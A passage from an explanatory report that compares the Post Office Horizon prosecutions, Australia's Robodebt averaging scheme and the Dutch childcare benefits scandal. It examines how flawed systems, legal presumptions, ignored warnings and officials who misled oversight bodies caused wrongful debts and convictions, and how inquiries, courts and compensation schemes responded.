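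Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, came closer than most to overcoming this. At her trial in October 2010, her computer expert suggested several ways Horizon might have gone wrong but had limited data to test them. The jury heard about the Callendar Square bug, but Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who gave evidence for the prosecution, did not think it explained her losses. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

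Lawyers and politicians disagree about how much the presumption contributed to such convictions. DIGIT reports that the government blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and believes no change to the presumption could stop a party from misleading a court. Misra's case partly supports this view, because a prosecution witness did testify that Horizon was reliable, so a rule requiring such testimony might have changed little. The presumption probably mattered more to people who never had a contested trial. A subpostmaster without an expert, whose lawyer told her that the court would assume the computer was right, had a strong reason to plead guilty.

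The ministry asked for views on reform between January and April 2025. Its proposed reform would cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or a fraud-detection program's output, but not material that a device only records, such as text messages and photographs.

Reform has since been slow. In February 2026 a group of members of the House of Lords proposed bringing back section 69, in an amendment reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Baroness Levitt, the justice minister, accepted that the presumption could create "an enormous obstacle for defendants". But she said the old rule would now cover text messages, medical records and printouts from the driver licensing agency, and could bring the criminal courts to a standstill. She seemed more sympathetic to a rule limited to cases that depend solely or mainly on computer evidence,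 according to her speech in Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*.

The group returned in March with a version that met much of this objection. Courts could still admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, and would have to be satisfied of its reliability only in other cases. Lord Arbuthnot, who had taken up the subpostmasters' cause while he was an MP, described a letter from the minister comparing other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols before courts rely on their output. He observed that criminal justice still functioned in those countries. The group nevertheless withdrew the amendment. Parallel Parliament records that Arbuthnot had left a meeting with the impression that the minister would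 act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases.

The presumption still appears to be in force. The committee that writes the rules discussed regulating expert witnesses, but the minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* contain no item on computer evidence. The amendments it signed that day, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, did not change the parts on expert evidence or hearsay. In September, the ministry still listed its call for evidence as closed, with no published outcome.

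### How the Post Office lost the argument

The Post Office had an early chance to change course in 2012, when pressure from Arbuthnot and other MPs led it to hire forensic accountants, Second Sight, to review subpostmasters' cases. In its interim report in July 2013, the firm said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems with the software. It also disclosed that two faults had affected a total of 76 branches, and criticized the support that subpostmasters received. The Post Office emphasized the first finding. But even a fault that affects only one branch in a hundred can ruin the person running that branch, however well Horizon works in general.

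That same month, a barrister named Simon Clarke advised the Post Office not to use Jenkins as a witness again, because he had known about faults and had not mentioned them in his evidence. The Post Office soon stopped prosecuting subpostmasters over Horizon shortfalls. It did not give Clarke's advice to the people already convicted, who learned of it only in 2020. It set up a mediation scheme, but in 2015 it ended Second Sight's work. In its final report that year, the firm concluded that the Post Office had often failed to look for the underlying cause of a shortfall.

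The subpostmasters then sued. Fraser's first judgment dealt with the contract, and the Post Office then asked him to step down for apparent bias. He refused, and the Court of Appeal would not hear a challenge. In December 2019 his second judgment found that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its successor, Horizon Online, introduced in 2010, also had a significant number of faults. It also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. Subpostmasters had been told that nobody else could have altered their figures, which removed one of the few explanations open to them. The Post Office settled the case for £57.75 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal costs.

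In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 people, including Hamilton and Misra, whose cases had depended on Horizon. It dismissed three other appeals because Horizon's reliability had not been essential to those prosecutions. The Post Office conceded that the 39 had not had fair trials, but in most of the cases it denied that prosecuting them at all had been an affront to justice. The court disagreed. It held that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall in an unreliable system as a certain loss and expecting the accused to disprove it. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

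Before Horizon, some branches used Capture, accounting software that the Post Office supplied on floppy disks. Lord Beamish, another campaigner, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal to reach the Court of Appeal. He said it seemed to be "carrying on the argument that the computer cannot be wrong", according to Parallel Parliament. He also said that when he first raised Capture, the Post Office replied that it held no information about the program.

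### Who knew, and who believed the denials?

In Volume 1 of its report, published in July 2025, the Inquiry found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the original Horizon reached the branches that it could produce false losses. A number of Post Office employees knew this or at the very least should have known it. The Inquiry made a firmer finding about Horizon Online, concluding that a number of people at both organizations knew it could do the same. The volume is mainly about the victims' suffering and compensation, and leaves the evidence for these conclusions to a later volume. The Inquiry has no power to determine criminal or civil liability.

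In the autumn of 2010, staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu met to discuss a fault known as the receipts and payments mismatch. If a subpostmaster cancelled the closing of a trading period and then, in the same session, moved into a new balancing period, a discrepancy could disappear from the branch's screen but remain in the central accounts. The branch would seem to balance even though, according to the Post Office, it owed money. The fault affected about 60 branches. According to a note of the meeting, the branches had not been told, and the risks included that branches might lose confidence in Horizon and that the news could affect legal cases. One of the solutions listed in the note was to alter the branches' figures, with a warning that this could lead to questions about tampering.

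A written account of this fault reached a Post Office lawyer a few days before Misra's trial, but her defense did not receive it. The lawyer told the Inquiry that he had not known about the fault at the time. Disbelief does not easily explain the meeting note, though, because the people at the meeting accepted that the fault was real and discussed what would happen if others found out.

A manager could accept that a mismatch had affected 60 branches and still honestly think that a subpostmaster who reported a fault at another branch was a thief. This is why a prosecutor's duty to disclose matters so much. It does not depend on whether the prosecutor believes the defendant, and it lets someone else judge whether a known fault is relevant. The Post Office could have been sincere about every case and still have failed in this duty.

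The Post Office's former leaders say they believed what they were told. Paula Vennells, the chief executive from 2012 to 2019, told the Inquiry in 2024 that she had been too trusting, and that Fujitsu's chief executive had compared Horizon's security to Fort Knox. Paul Patterson, the head of Fujitsu's European business, apologized for its part in the prosecutions but did not accept that it had kept the faults to itself, saying all parties had known about them from the start. Jenkins told the Inquiry that nobody had properly explained to him the duties of an expert witness. Each account shifts some of the blame to others, so none is strong evidence on its own. Vennells's is plausible for a chief executive who depended on briefings, but less persuasive after July 2013, when the Post Office had both Second Sight's report and Clarke's advice.

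The Post Office could blame its branch managers with less deceit than its record might suggest. Fujitsu's engineers knew about faults but did not decide whom to prosecute. Helpline staff heard the complaints but could not see the error log. Investigators assumed that shortfalls were real and looked for the person responsible. Some people sincerely passed on assurances about Horizon that others had reason to doubt, and each guilty plea seemed to confirm that the system was right. People also accepted these assurances more easily because they trusted a machine's output over a person's word and assumed the worst of certain people, two habits that later sections examine.

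The Inquiry has not yet said how it divides the responsibility. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026), by a journalist who has followed the case for years, reported that the Inquiry would be sending advance warnings to people facing criticism until at least the end of August. No later volume appears to have been published by early December 2026. The police are waiting for the final report before they recommend any charges.

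## Why did complaints and staff warnings fail to stop Robodebt?

Anyone with a few payslips could check the rule behind Robodebt, whereas subpostmasters could not examine the software behind their false shortfalls. Government lawyers objected to the rule in 2014, before the scheme began. Compliance staff, recipients, charities and tribunal members objected later, but the scheme still ran for more than four years.

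### How averaging created a debt

Australian benefits for people who are studying or out of work depend on what they earn in each fortnight. The tax office, however, gave the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, a figure for the whole year. Robodebt spread this figure evenly:

assumed fortnightly income = income for the year ÷ 26

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and then loses her job. She claims benefits from January to June and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Averaging spreads her income over the whole year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$100 a fortnight (an invented rule), the department would calculate that it had overpaid her by A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, even though she owes nothing.

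In this example, the tax office's figure and the woman's reports are correct, and the program divides correctly. The error comes from assuming that she earned the same amount all year. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage, but many people on benefits don't have one. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the Royal Commission, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that the assumption is especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

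### How the burden of proof moved to recipients

Human Services had for years compared its records with the tax office's and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked employers for payroll details. They seldom used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income had been steady, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

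Under Robodebt, the department wrote to the recipient asking her to explain the mismatch. If she supplied evidence of what she had earned each fortnight, the department could use that. If she did not reply, or could not find the evidence, it used the average and demanded repayment, sometimes with a 10% penalty. The reviews went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so someone who received a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from a café job she had left six years before. The department, unlike the recipient, had the legal power to obtain payroll records from employers.

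The new procedure also treated a failure to reply as evidence of a debt. People may leave a letter unanswered because they have moved, are ill or don't understand it, and none of these makes it more likely that they owe money. Once the department had raised a debt, it could deduct the money from future benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

Moving the work to recipients made a much larger scheme possible. The plan was for 866,857 reviews, which would have taken about 43 years at the old rate.

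### What officials knew before the scheme began

Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the Human Services branch that devised the scheme, worried in 2014 that nobody had tested the idea with policy staff, lawyers or outside groups. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that her director, Jason Ryman, shared her doubts but felt he had no time to act on them. In 2014 the department also compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated manually, and just over 95% differed. This result doesn't show how large the errors were or whom they favored, but it was a strong reason to find out before billing anyone.

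The clearest warnings came from the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law. Its lawyers advised in 2014 that a debt calculated by averaging might not comply with the law, which required the government to assess income by the fortnight. In January 2015 Andrew Whitecross, an acting group manager at the department, advised strongly against the proposal. Human Services officials drafted a reply, but they later accepted that it had not sensibly answered the legal advice.

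In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, read a brief that said the proposal would need a change in the law, and approved further work on it. Human Services then removed any explicit mention of averaging from the version for Cabinet, which stated that the new approach "will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on March 25.

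Ryman and a colleague said that staff had always used averaging as a last resort, and that the new scheme did the same. Both the Royal Commission and the anti-corruption commission that later investigated accepted that they sincerely believed this. But staff had previously turned to averaging after an officer had looked for better evidence and failed to find it, while the new scheme could use it because someone had not answered a letter.

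In a pilot in May and June 2015, about 60% of the 2,600 people involved did not respond to the department, far more than it had assumed. Staff drafted a brief on the results for Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary (its most senior official), but an email from November 2015, after the scheme had begun on July 1, recorded that the brief would not go to her. The Royal Commission could not tell whether she had been told the results orally or whether her staff had been afraid to give her bad news.

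### What happened when staff objected

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, was well placed to notice the fault because she handled many files and knew how the department used to check them. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk that the new process did not collect the information needed to investigate a mismatch. "We are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists," she wrote, in a message that Macdonald quotes. She then took her concerns to her assistant director and director, but the process did not change.

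In January 2017, when the press was heavily criticizing the scheme, Campbell told staff by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor replied that Campbell was being misled. Taylor met senior officials, who assured her they were considering her suggestions, according to The Canberra Times. She retired that July, convinced that nothing would change.

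Taylor had assumed that the facts had not reached the top of the department. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had known since early 2015 that the scheme would use averaging, and that she failed to engage with Taylor's concerns. If so, Taylor's email could not have worked as she hoped, because Campbell already knew about the averaging. Taylor needed to reach someone who did not know about it and had the power to stop the scheme.

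Other staff raised objections through their union, which wrote to ministers and executives and got little meaningful response. The Royal Commission cautioned that the staff who gave evidence to it might not be typical.

### What happened when recipients complained

Complaints surged in late 2016 and strained the department's system for handling them. Advocacy groups such as the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS) also wrote to ministers and officials on recipients' behalf.

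These complaints did change the scheme. Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, ordered improvements, including a manual step before staff applied an average. From February to August 2017, the department stopped applying averages to people who had received a first letter but had not finished their review. ACOSS had objected to both the way the scheme operated and its basic design. Tudge fixed some of the operational problems but did not address its objections to averaging or the burden of proof. Better letters and a better website could help only people who had payslips.

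The department and its critics also argued about the error rate. The department announced that about 80% of the first letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt, and critics replied that the other 20% were errors. Neither figure measured how often the debts were correct. If the woman in the example above had not replied, averaging would have given her a debt and she would have counted among the 80%. To measure accuracy, the department needed to compare a sample of debts with payroll records, much as its staff had done in 2014.

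Tudge's office also used the press against people who complained. The Royal Commission found that Tudge used information about individual recipients to distract from the scheme's problems and discourage criticism, and called this an abuse of power. His conduct gave other recipients a reason to keep quiet, which could make a fault look rarer than it was.

By July 2017 Tudge knew that at least two recipients had died by suicide and that their families had named the scheme as a factor. The department investigated one of these cases but looked mainly at whether staff had followed procedure. Neither Tudge nor the department began a review of the whole scheme.

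### How the department lost cases and kept the rule

A recipient could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn the department's decision. On March 8, 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data was not enough to prove a debt. He told the department to recalculate the recipient's debt from fortnightly pay records. One of the department's lawyers concluded there were no grounds for an appeal, and the department did not appeal this decision or similar later ones.

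The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so when one recipient won, others could not cite the ruling. The Canberra Times explained that an appeal to the tribunal's second level would have made the issue public. The department could therefore lose a case, correct that person's debt and continue averaging other recipients' income.

Losing individual cases also cost the department much less than changing the rule would have. The scheme's unlawful debts averaged about A$4,070 each. If 1,000 people had won at the tribunal and paid nothing, the department would have given up about A$4 million. Applying the tribunal's reasoning to everyone would have put about A$1.76 billion at risk. The difference came from people who didn't appeal, perhaps because they were ill or trusted the letter.

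The department argued that tribunal members disagreed about averaging, so it did not have to follow those who rejected it. That disagreement was a good reason to appeal for a ruling from a higher authority. In 2018 the government began an appeal against another decision but dropped it. It had internal advice that the case would bring the question of legality into public view and undermine the scheme's "whole approach".

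Elizabeth Bundy, who managed the department's appeals branch, told the Royal Commission that she had not read Carney's decision. She said that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily (2023), though that is about 33 decisions per person. The branch had prepared a summary of the cases about Robodebt, which Bundy sent to Annette Musolino, the department's chief lawyer, in April and May 2017. The May version listed Carney's decision and stated that there were no grounds for an appeal. So the department had already picked out the important cases, but it had no procedure that required anyone to ask what they meant for the other debts.

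On February 4, 2019, a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the department recalculated it five days later. The Royal Commission concluded that the government was trying to avoid a ruling on income averaging in her case and in another that began in June.

Meanwhile, legal advice moved slowly through both departments. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services draft advice on whether averaging was lawful. The department paid for the advice but never had it finalized, and the officials who most needed to see it never did. In March 2019 government lawyers advised that Masterton had good prospects and recommended asking senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, about the whole scheme. Preparing that request took five months. The Solicitor-General's opinion against averaging arrived on September 24, but the minister then responsible did not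 see it until October 29. The government announced on November 19 that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone.

### How officials misled the Ombudsman

The best chance of stopping the scheme early came in January 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. The Ombudsman's staff rightly asked whether the scheme was legal.

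They met officials from both departments on January 16. According to the Royal Commission, the Social Services officials at the meeting knew about the 2014 legal advice but did not mention it. Their department then obtained new legal advice that defended averaging as a last resort. The Commission found that this advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

In February the Ombudsman's staff asked Social Services for its legal advice. The Royal Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, decided to withhold the 2014 advice. But Human Services had already given the Ombudsman the brief that Morrison signed in 2015, and the Ombudsman's staff noticed that it mentioned a change in the law. When they asked about this, Social Services sent both pieces of advice on March 1. It falsely claimed that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet Social Services' earlier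 concerns.

The Ombudsman's office therefore had the unfavorable advice before it reported in April, along with a false reason to disregard it. It also had a letter from Finn Pratt, the secretary of Social Services, stating that the scheme complied with the law. Pratt did not know about the 2014 advice and had not checked. The Ombudsman gave Pratt's assurance substantial weight, and both departments then cited the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme, which made an assurance from Social Services look like an independent finding. A legal opinion from someone outside both departments might have exposed the problem.

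The Ombudsman examined the scheme again in 2018, and a draft of his second report included a section on its legality. In March 2019 Renée Leon, who had succeeded Campbell at Human Services, told him that the legal position was "not uncertain" and urged him to remove the section, which he did. She received the advice on Masterton's case on March 27, two days before the Ombudsman sent her the final version, but did not correct what she had told him.

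The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that agency heads be legally required to help the Ombudsman's investigations, that important first-level tribunal decisions be published, and that frontline staff have better ways to give feedback.

### Why the savings made correction costly

The government had counted Robodebt's expected savings in its budget before the scheme had recovered any money. The package containing it was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and later expansions raised the forecast to A$4.77 billion. Most of these savings depended on averaging, because checking every case by hand would have required far more staff. An official who accepted that averaging was wrong would have had to tell ministers that the government would not get much of the money and might have to refund what it had already collected.

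The Royal Commission found that this pressure shaped the scheme from the start, and that stopping was never an option for the people running it. But the scheme saved only about A$406 million, far less than forecast, and cost A$971 million to run, suspend and wind back, a net loss of A$565 million before compensation. By early 2017 it was becoming apparent that the scheme would never deliver the promised savings, so even an official who cared only about the budget had reason to reconsider.

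### Who was misled, and who had the facts?

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In March 2026, its *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 by telling them that the revised proposal would not use averaging, while the departments were preparing it for Cabinet. Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offense beyond reasonable doubt.

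Wilson knew the facts by 2017, but both inquiries accepted that in early 2015 she believed Human Services had dropped averaging. The anti-corruption commission concluded that she learned the truth after the scheme was approved and was eventually persuaded that the scheme needed no change in the law. The commission also concluded that she then did not tell the Ombudsman how she had first been misled. Telling him would also have meant admitting that her own department had failed to check.

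The commission found that the other four, Campbell, Musolino, Morrison and Catherine Halbert of Social Services, had not acted corruptly. Corruption was a narrower question than whether they had failed in their jobs, including in how they handled the warnings. The commission agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of how officials had run the scheme. SBS reported that a separate inquiry into public servants' conduct found that Campbell, Leon and ten others had breached the code of conduct.

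The two commissions disagreed most about Morrison. The Royal Commission held that he allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he knew the scheme would use averaging and did not ask why the need for a new law had disappeared. The anti-corruption commission thought he was entitled to rely on his departments' advice, since this was one of 51 proposals in his part of the budget. It added that if he had asked, officials would probably have told him that they now understood the scheme better and that it was lawful. This is a plausible defense of Morrison, but it suggests that a minister's question would have achieved little unless somebody independent had answered it.

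Later ministers relied on the same departments for advice. Michael Keenan, who took over Human Services in December 2017, knew that averaging could produce inaccurate debts, but his officials told him the scheme's legal basis was "sound". Leon asked Musolino more than once in 2018 whether the scheme was lawful, and by Leon's account Musolino said it was. The Royal Commission found that Musolino had no reasonable basis for such confidence.

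### Refunds and settlements

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment approving the latest settlement, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them, and later agreed to refund this money and cancel the remaining debts. A class action that began on the day the government abandoned averaging led to a first settlement of about A$112 million in June 2021.

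The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents, including many that the recipients' lawyers did not have in 2021. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two recipients sought to appeal against the first settlement, and the government agreed to a second, which Beach approved on June 23, 2026. It provides up to A$475 million in compensation, plus legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Services Australia, as the Human Services department is now called, expects to finish the fixed payments in March 2027, according to its page *New robodebt class action settlement* (updated October 2026). People who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least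 mid-2028.

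## Why did Dutch parents fail to clear themselves of fraud?

Many of the Dutch parents had made a mistake, such as leaving a form unsigned or missing a small payment, unlike the people who received Robodebt debts after reporting their income correctly. The tax authority could then reclaim a whole year's childcare benefit, and it often recorded that the parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Insisting that the mistake was honest did little to help, because the parent would owe the same amount either way.

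### How a small mistake became a large debt

Childcare benefit covers part of the cost of care for parents who work or study. The tax authority pays it in advance and settles the final amount the following year. To keep the money, a parent has to prove how many hours of care her child received, what the care cost and that she paid every invoice in full, as National Ombudsman investigators Van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder (2017) explain in *Geen powerplay maar fair play*.

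Suppose, with invented figures, that a year of childcare costs €12,000 and the benefit covers €10,000 of it. The mother should pay the other €2,000 but misreads an invoice and pays €1,800. If the authority reduced her benefit in proportion, it would calculate:

benefit due = €10,000 × (€11,800 ÷ €12,000) ≈ €9,833

Under the authority's "all or nothing" rule, parents who had not paid the full cost were entitled to nothing, so she would have to repay €10,000 rather than €167. The same slip in three successive years would cost her €30,000.

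The authority also automatically labeled anyone who owed more than €3,000 as a case of "intent or gross negligence", which ruled out repayment in monthly installments, according to *Renske Leijten*, a Dutch News interview with an MP who campaigned for the parents. The mother in the example would get the label for a debt of €10,000 but not for one of €167. The strict rule therefore created the debt that the authority then treated as evidence of her bad faith. In 2020 an internal investigation found that the authority had applied the label unjustly in 96% of cases.

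### How parents came under suspicion

Most checks began with a routine comparison of records. The authority wrote to a parent if her childcare provider had not submitted its annual figures, or if those figures differed significantly from her application. It sent about 193,000 of these letters a year between 2007 and 2018, and 87% of parents replied to the letter or a reminder, according to Palmen (2026), the junior finance minister now responsible for compensating the parents.

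The authority's risk-scoring model added to these checks by sending staff the applications it rated most likely to be wrong. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

Other parents came under suspicion as a group. In 2013 the press exposed criminals who had registered "phantom residents", many from Bulgaria, to collect benefits, and parliament gave inspectors wider powers. A special team, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), looked for intermediaries who might be organizing fraud, such as agencies that matched parents with childminders. One of its cases, CAF 11, involved about 232 families who used the same agency.

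In November 2013, inspectors made unannounced visits to 20 childminders who worked with this agency and found missing or inconsistent timesheets at many of them. The inspectors advised the authority to invite each parent to bring in her own evidence. In May 2014, they inspected the agency's books and had further doubts. Van den Berg and colleagues point out that the inspectors did not determine on either occasion whether any individual parent was entitled to the benefit. The authority nevertheless decided to stop all the parents' payments from September 1 and review their cases afterward.

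Officials called this the "80/20" approach. They assumed that about 80% of the parents in a suspect group were at fault, and accepted that they would also harm the 20% who were not. Even if that guess was right for CAF 11, the authority knowingly cut off about 46 innocent families. Staff also could not use the guess to tell which families those were.

Most of the harm seems to have come from the law, policy and human decisions, though some accounts put the risk model at the center of the scandal and there is no reliable way to put a percentage on each cause. The model influenced who came under suspicion, and automated processing made it easier to treat thousands of parents alike. But the model did not set the size of anyone's debt or decide how staff handled an objection. If the authority had picked parents at random, the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined many of them. The mother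 in the example would have owed €167 if the authority had kept the model but reduced benefits in proportion. In CAF 11, people chose the agency and decided to stop the payments.

### What happened when a parent objected

In mid-July 2014, the authority told the CAF 11 parents by letter that their benefit would stop. About a week later, it wrote again to ask for evidence. It reviewed what they sent and confirmed the decision for almost all of them in August. It did not say in its letters which documents were missing or wrong, and it never gave parents a second chance to supply them. Parents who wanted to object therefore had to guess which part of their evidence the authority had rejected.

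She also had to keep paying for childcare while she waited, often hundreds of euros a month, because she could lose her right to the benefit if she left any of the year's costs unpaid. Few parents could afford this. When they fell behind, the authority concluded that they had not paid the full cost for 2014 and reclaimed the benefit for January to August too. According to Nextens, the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, found that one family could not pay for the last four months because the authority had suddenly stopped the benefit.

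The parents filed 390 objections. The authority missed the legal deadline for 41% of them, by an average of 18 months, and did not tell the parents about the delay. The agency's director, who began complaining in October 2014, also had to wait until December 2016 for the inspectors' report on his own books.

Many parents could not see what officials had written about them. In November 2019 a group went to a tax office to ask for their files, and Menno Snel, the junior minister, promised to deliver them within a month. *Toeslagenouders die benadeeld worden omdat hun dossiers niet worden verstrekt* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), a transcript from the lower house of parliament, shows that MPs were still debating missing files more than six years later. The courts may not have seen everything either. In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), a parliamentary committee concluded that officials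 did not put openness first when they compiled files for lawsuits or answered MPs' questions, and that in several cases they withheld or delayed information to get the legal or political result they wanted.

Even a complete file might not have saved a parent, because the Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, when it allowed benefits to be reduced in proportion. The committee found that the law did not compel the earlier reading, and that the administrative courts had explained away the general principles that should have protected people from disproportionate decisions. The courts had deferred to the authority's interpretation, but the authority took their rulings as confirmation that it was right, and officials could cite them as a reason not to change the practice.

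### How suspicion made parents less credible

Suppose a mother says she handed in her invoices at a tax office, but they are not in her file. An official who thinks she is honest will suspect that a colleague lost them, while one who already thinks she is a fraudster will take their absence as proof that she is lying. The missing invoices fit both explanations equally well, so the official's prior opinion of her determines which one the official believes. She might well be telling the truth. Palmen has told parliament of parents who took their letters to a tax office counter, where staff did not always register them correctly.

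The government's later criteria for identifying biased treatment show how this suspicion worked in practice. Ministerie van Financiën (2026) lists five: stopping a benefit without an individual assessment, demanding too broad a range of documents, conducting a "zero tolerance" investigation, not asking for more information when something was missing, and refusing or cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity. Officials would normally ask for a missing document if they thought a parent had made an innocent mistake, but they had less reason to ask if they thought she was a fraudster, and so never received evidence that could have changed their minds.

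Parents could come to share the authority's suspicion. According to the transcript of a 2019 Tweede Kamer debate, an MP said that a parent who heard nothing for months would begin to wonder whether she or the childcare agency had done something wrong. A parent who doubts herself is less likely to insist that the authority has made a mistake.

Nationality also affected which parents the tax authority suspected. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority had illegally kept records of parents' second nationalities and had discriminated by using nationality in its risk model. About 11,000 parents underwent extra checks because they had dual nationality, according to Dutch News' *Former civil servant takes over child benefit scandal portfolio* (2024).

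Extra checks can make a group look dishonest even if its members make no more mistakes than anyone else. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 parents, and 10% of each group have made a paperwork error. If the authority checks 20% of the first group and 5% of the second, it will find about 20 errors in the first and 5 in the second. Anyone who compared only these totals might conclude that the first group was four times as unreliable.

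These findings concern whom the authority selected for checks. They do not show how often caseworkers disbelieved a parent because of her background, which would be testimonial injustice. But a parent the authority had selected partly because of her nationality was already a suspect when she objected, whatever her caseworker thought of her.

### The warnings of 2017

Officials had heard for years that the rule was too harsh. In August 2013, civil servants at the Ministry of Social Affairs, which was responsible for childcare policy, warned that reclaiming the full benefit was a severe punishment for parents who had not known they were doing anything wrong.

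In 2017 Sandra Palmen, then a senior lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted illegally when it stopped the CAF 11 benefits and that it should compensate some of the parents. Managers discussed the memo but did not act on it. Palmen moved to another department, and the authority quietly wound up her team. The memo became public only in autumn 2020, after MPs asked questions and a few weeks before a parliamentary committee began its hearings.

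Unlike most parents, Palmen was an expert with access to the authority's own records, and nobody suspected her of fraud. Her warning therefore probably didn't fail for lack of credibility. Accepting her advice would have meant paying compensation and perhaps reopening other cases. Some ministers and senior officials later said they had not known that the authority was breaking the law. If so, her memo never reached them.

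The Ombudsman published his findings on CAF 11 that August. He concluded that the authority had treated the families disproportionately harshly, could have achieved the same goal by less drastic means, and should apologize and offer them something for their suffering. He also noted that he had found a similar problem in an earlier case, in which 3,745 families had waited three to six months for a different child benefit.

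The authority and the ministries nevertheless treated CAF 11 as an isolated case whose problems they had already solved. A month after the Ombudsman's report, officials sent the junior finance minister a memo about it. The memo, Ministerie van Financiën's *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang de juridische gevolgen van excuses aan burgers* (2017), dealt with the legal consequences of apologizing to citizens. The Ombudsman later had to repeat his recommendation to Snel.

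### Two parliamentary reports

*Ongekend onrecht* examined what ministers and top officials had known. Presenting the report, committee chair Van Dam (2020) said that these ministers and officials had had several chances to prevent, reduce or repair the harm. The committee listed reasons why they had not: the courts had upheld the practice, several ministries shared responsibility, senior people paid more attention to policy than to how it worked in practice, and they feared the financial, legal and publicity consequences of admitting a mistake. It accepted none of them as an excuse. Because the committee had to finish within months, its remit left out lower-ranking officials, blacklists and the use of nationality in risk profiles.

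A second committee, with a wider remit, asked how this could have happened. Its report was *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and the law"), and it blamed all three branches of government:

- Parliament passed complicated laws that made citizens responsible for avoiding mistakes and erased much of the difference between a mistake and fraud. MPs and journalists also pushed for tougher enforcement.
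- The government cut the budgets of the agencies that paid benefits and counted on money from wrongly paid claims to justify further checks. This gave the agencies an incentive to look for fraud even where there was none.
- The administrative courts knew how devastating the results were but failed to protect people.

These findings help explain why parents' appeals failed. The courts, the ministers and parliament could each have corrected the tax authority, but all had helped create or uphold the rules it applied. The committee recommended moving the Council of State's judges into the ordinary judiciary, giving people a right to personal contact with the government and making legal aid easier to get.

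Many of the people responsible had been told about the harm and did not consider it a good enough reason to change course, so "blind" is too lenient a description of some of their conduct. By the committee's own account, the courts were aware of the consequences, and the tax authority had Palmen's memo.

### Did the government then believe too many parents?

In January 2021, the month it resigned, the cabinet responded to the first report in a letter to parliament, Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021), which also introduced a scheme to pay victims a flat sum quickly. Parents recognized as victims received at least €30,000. Officials assumed that the authority's records of its letters were incomplete. If a parent said she had never received a request for evidence, and the compensation office could not find the letter, the office normally believed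 her and concluded that the authority had treated her with bias.

On June 15, 2026, the newspaper *NRC* reported that the government had wrongly compensated at least 20,000 of the 44,000 recipients, citing internal emails and memos and seven unnamed people who had been closely involved. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), officials had warned from the start that records of the letters existed, but senior officials and politicians ignored them because they feared being accused of treating citizens unfairly again. *NRC* also reported that the extra cases had delayed help for real victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026).

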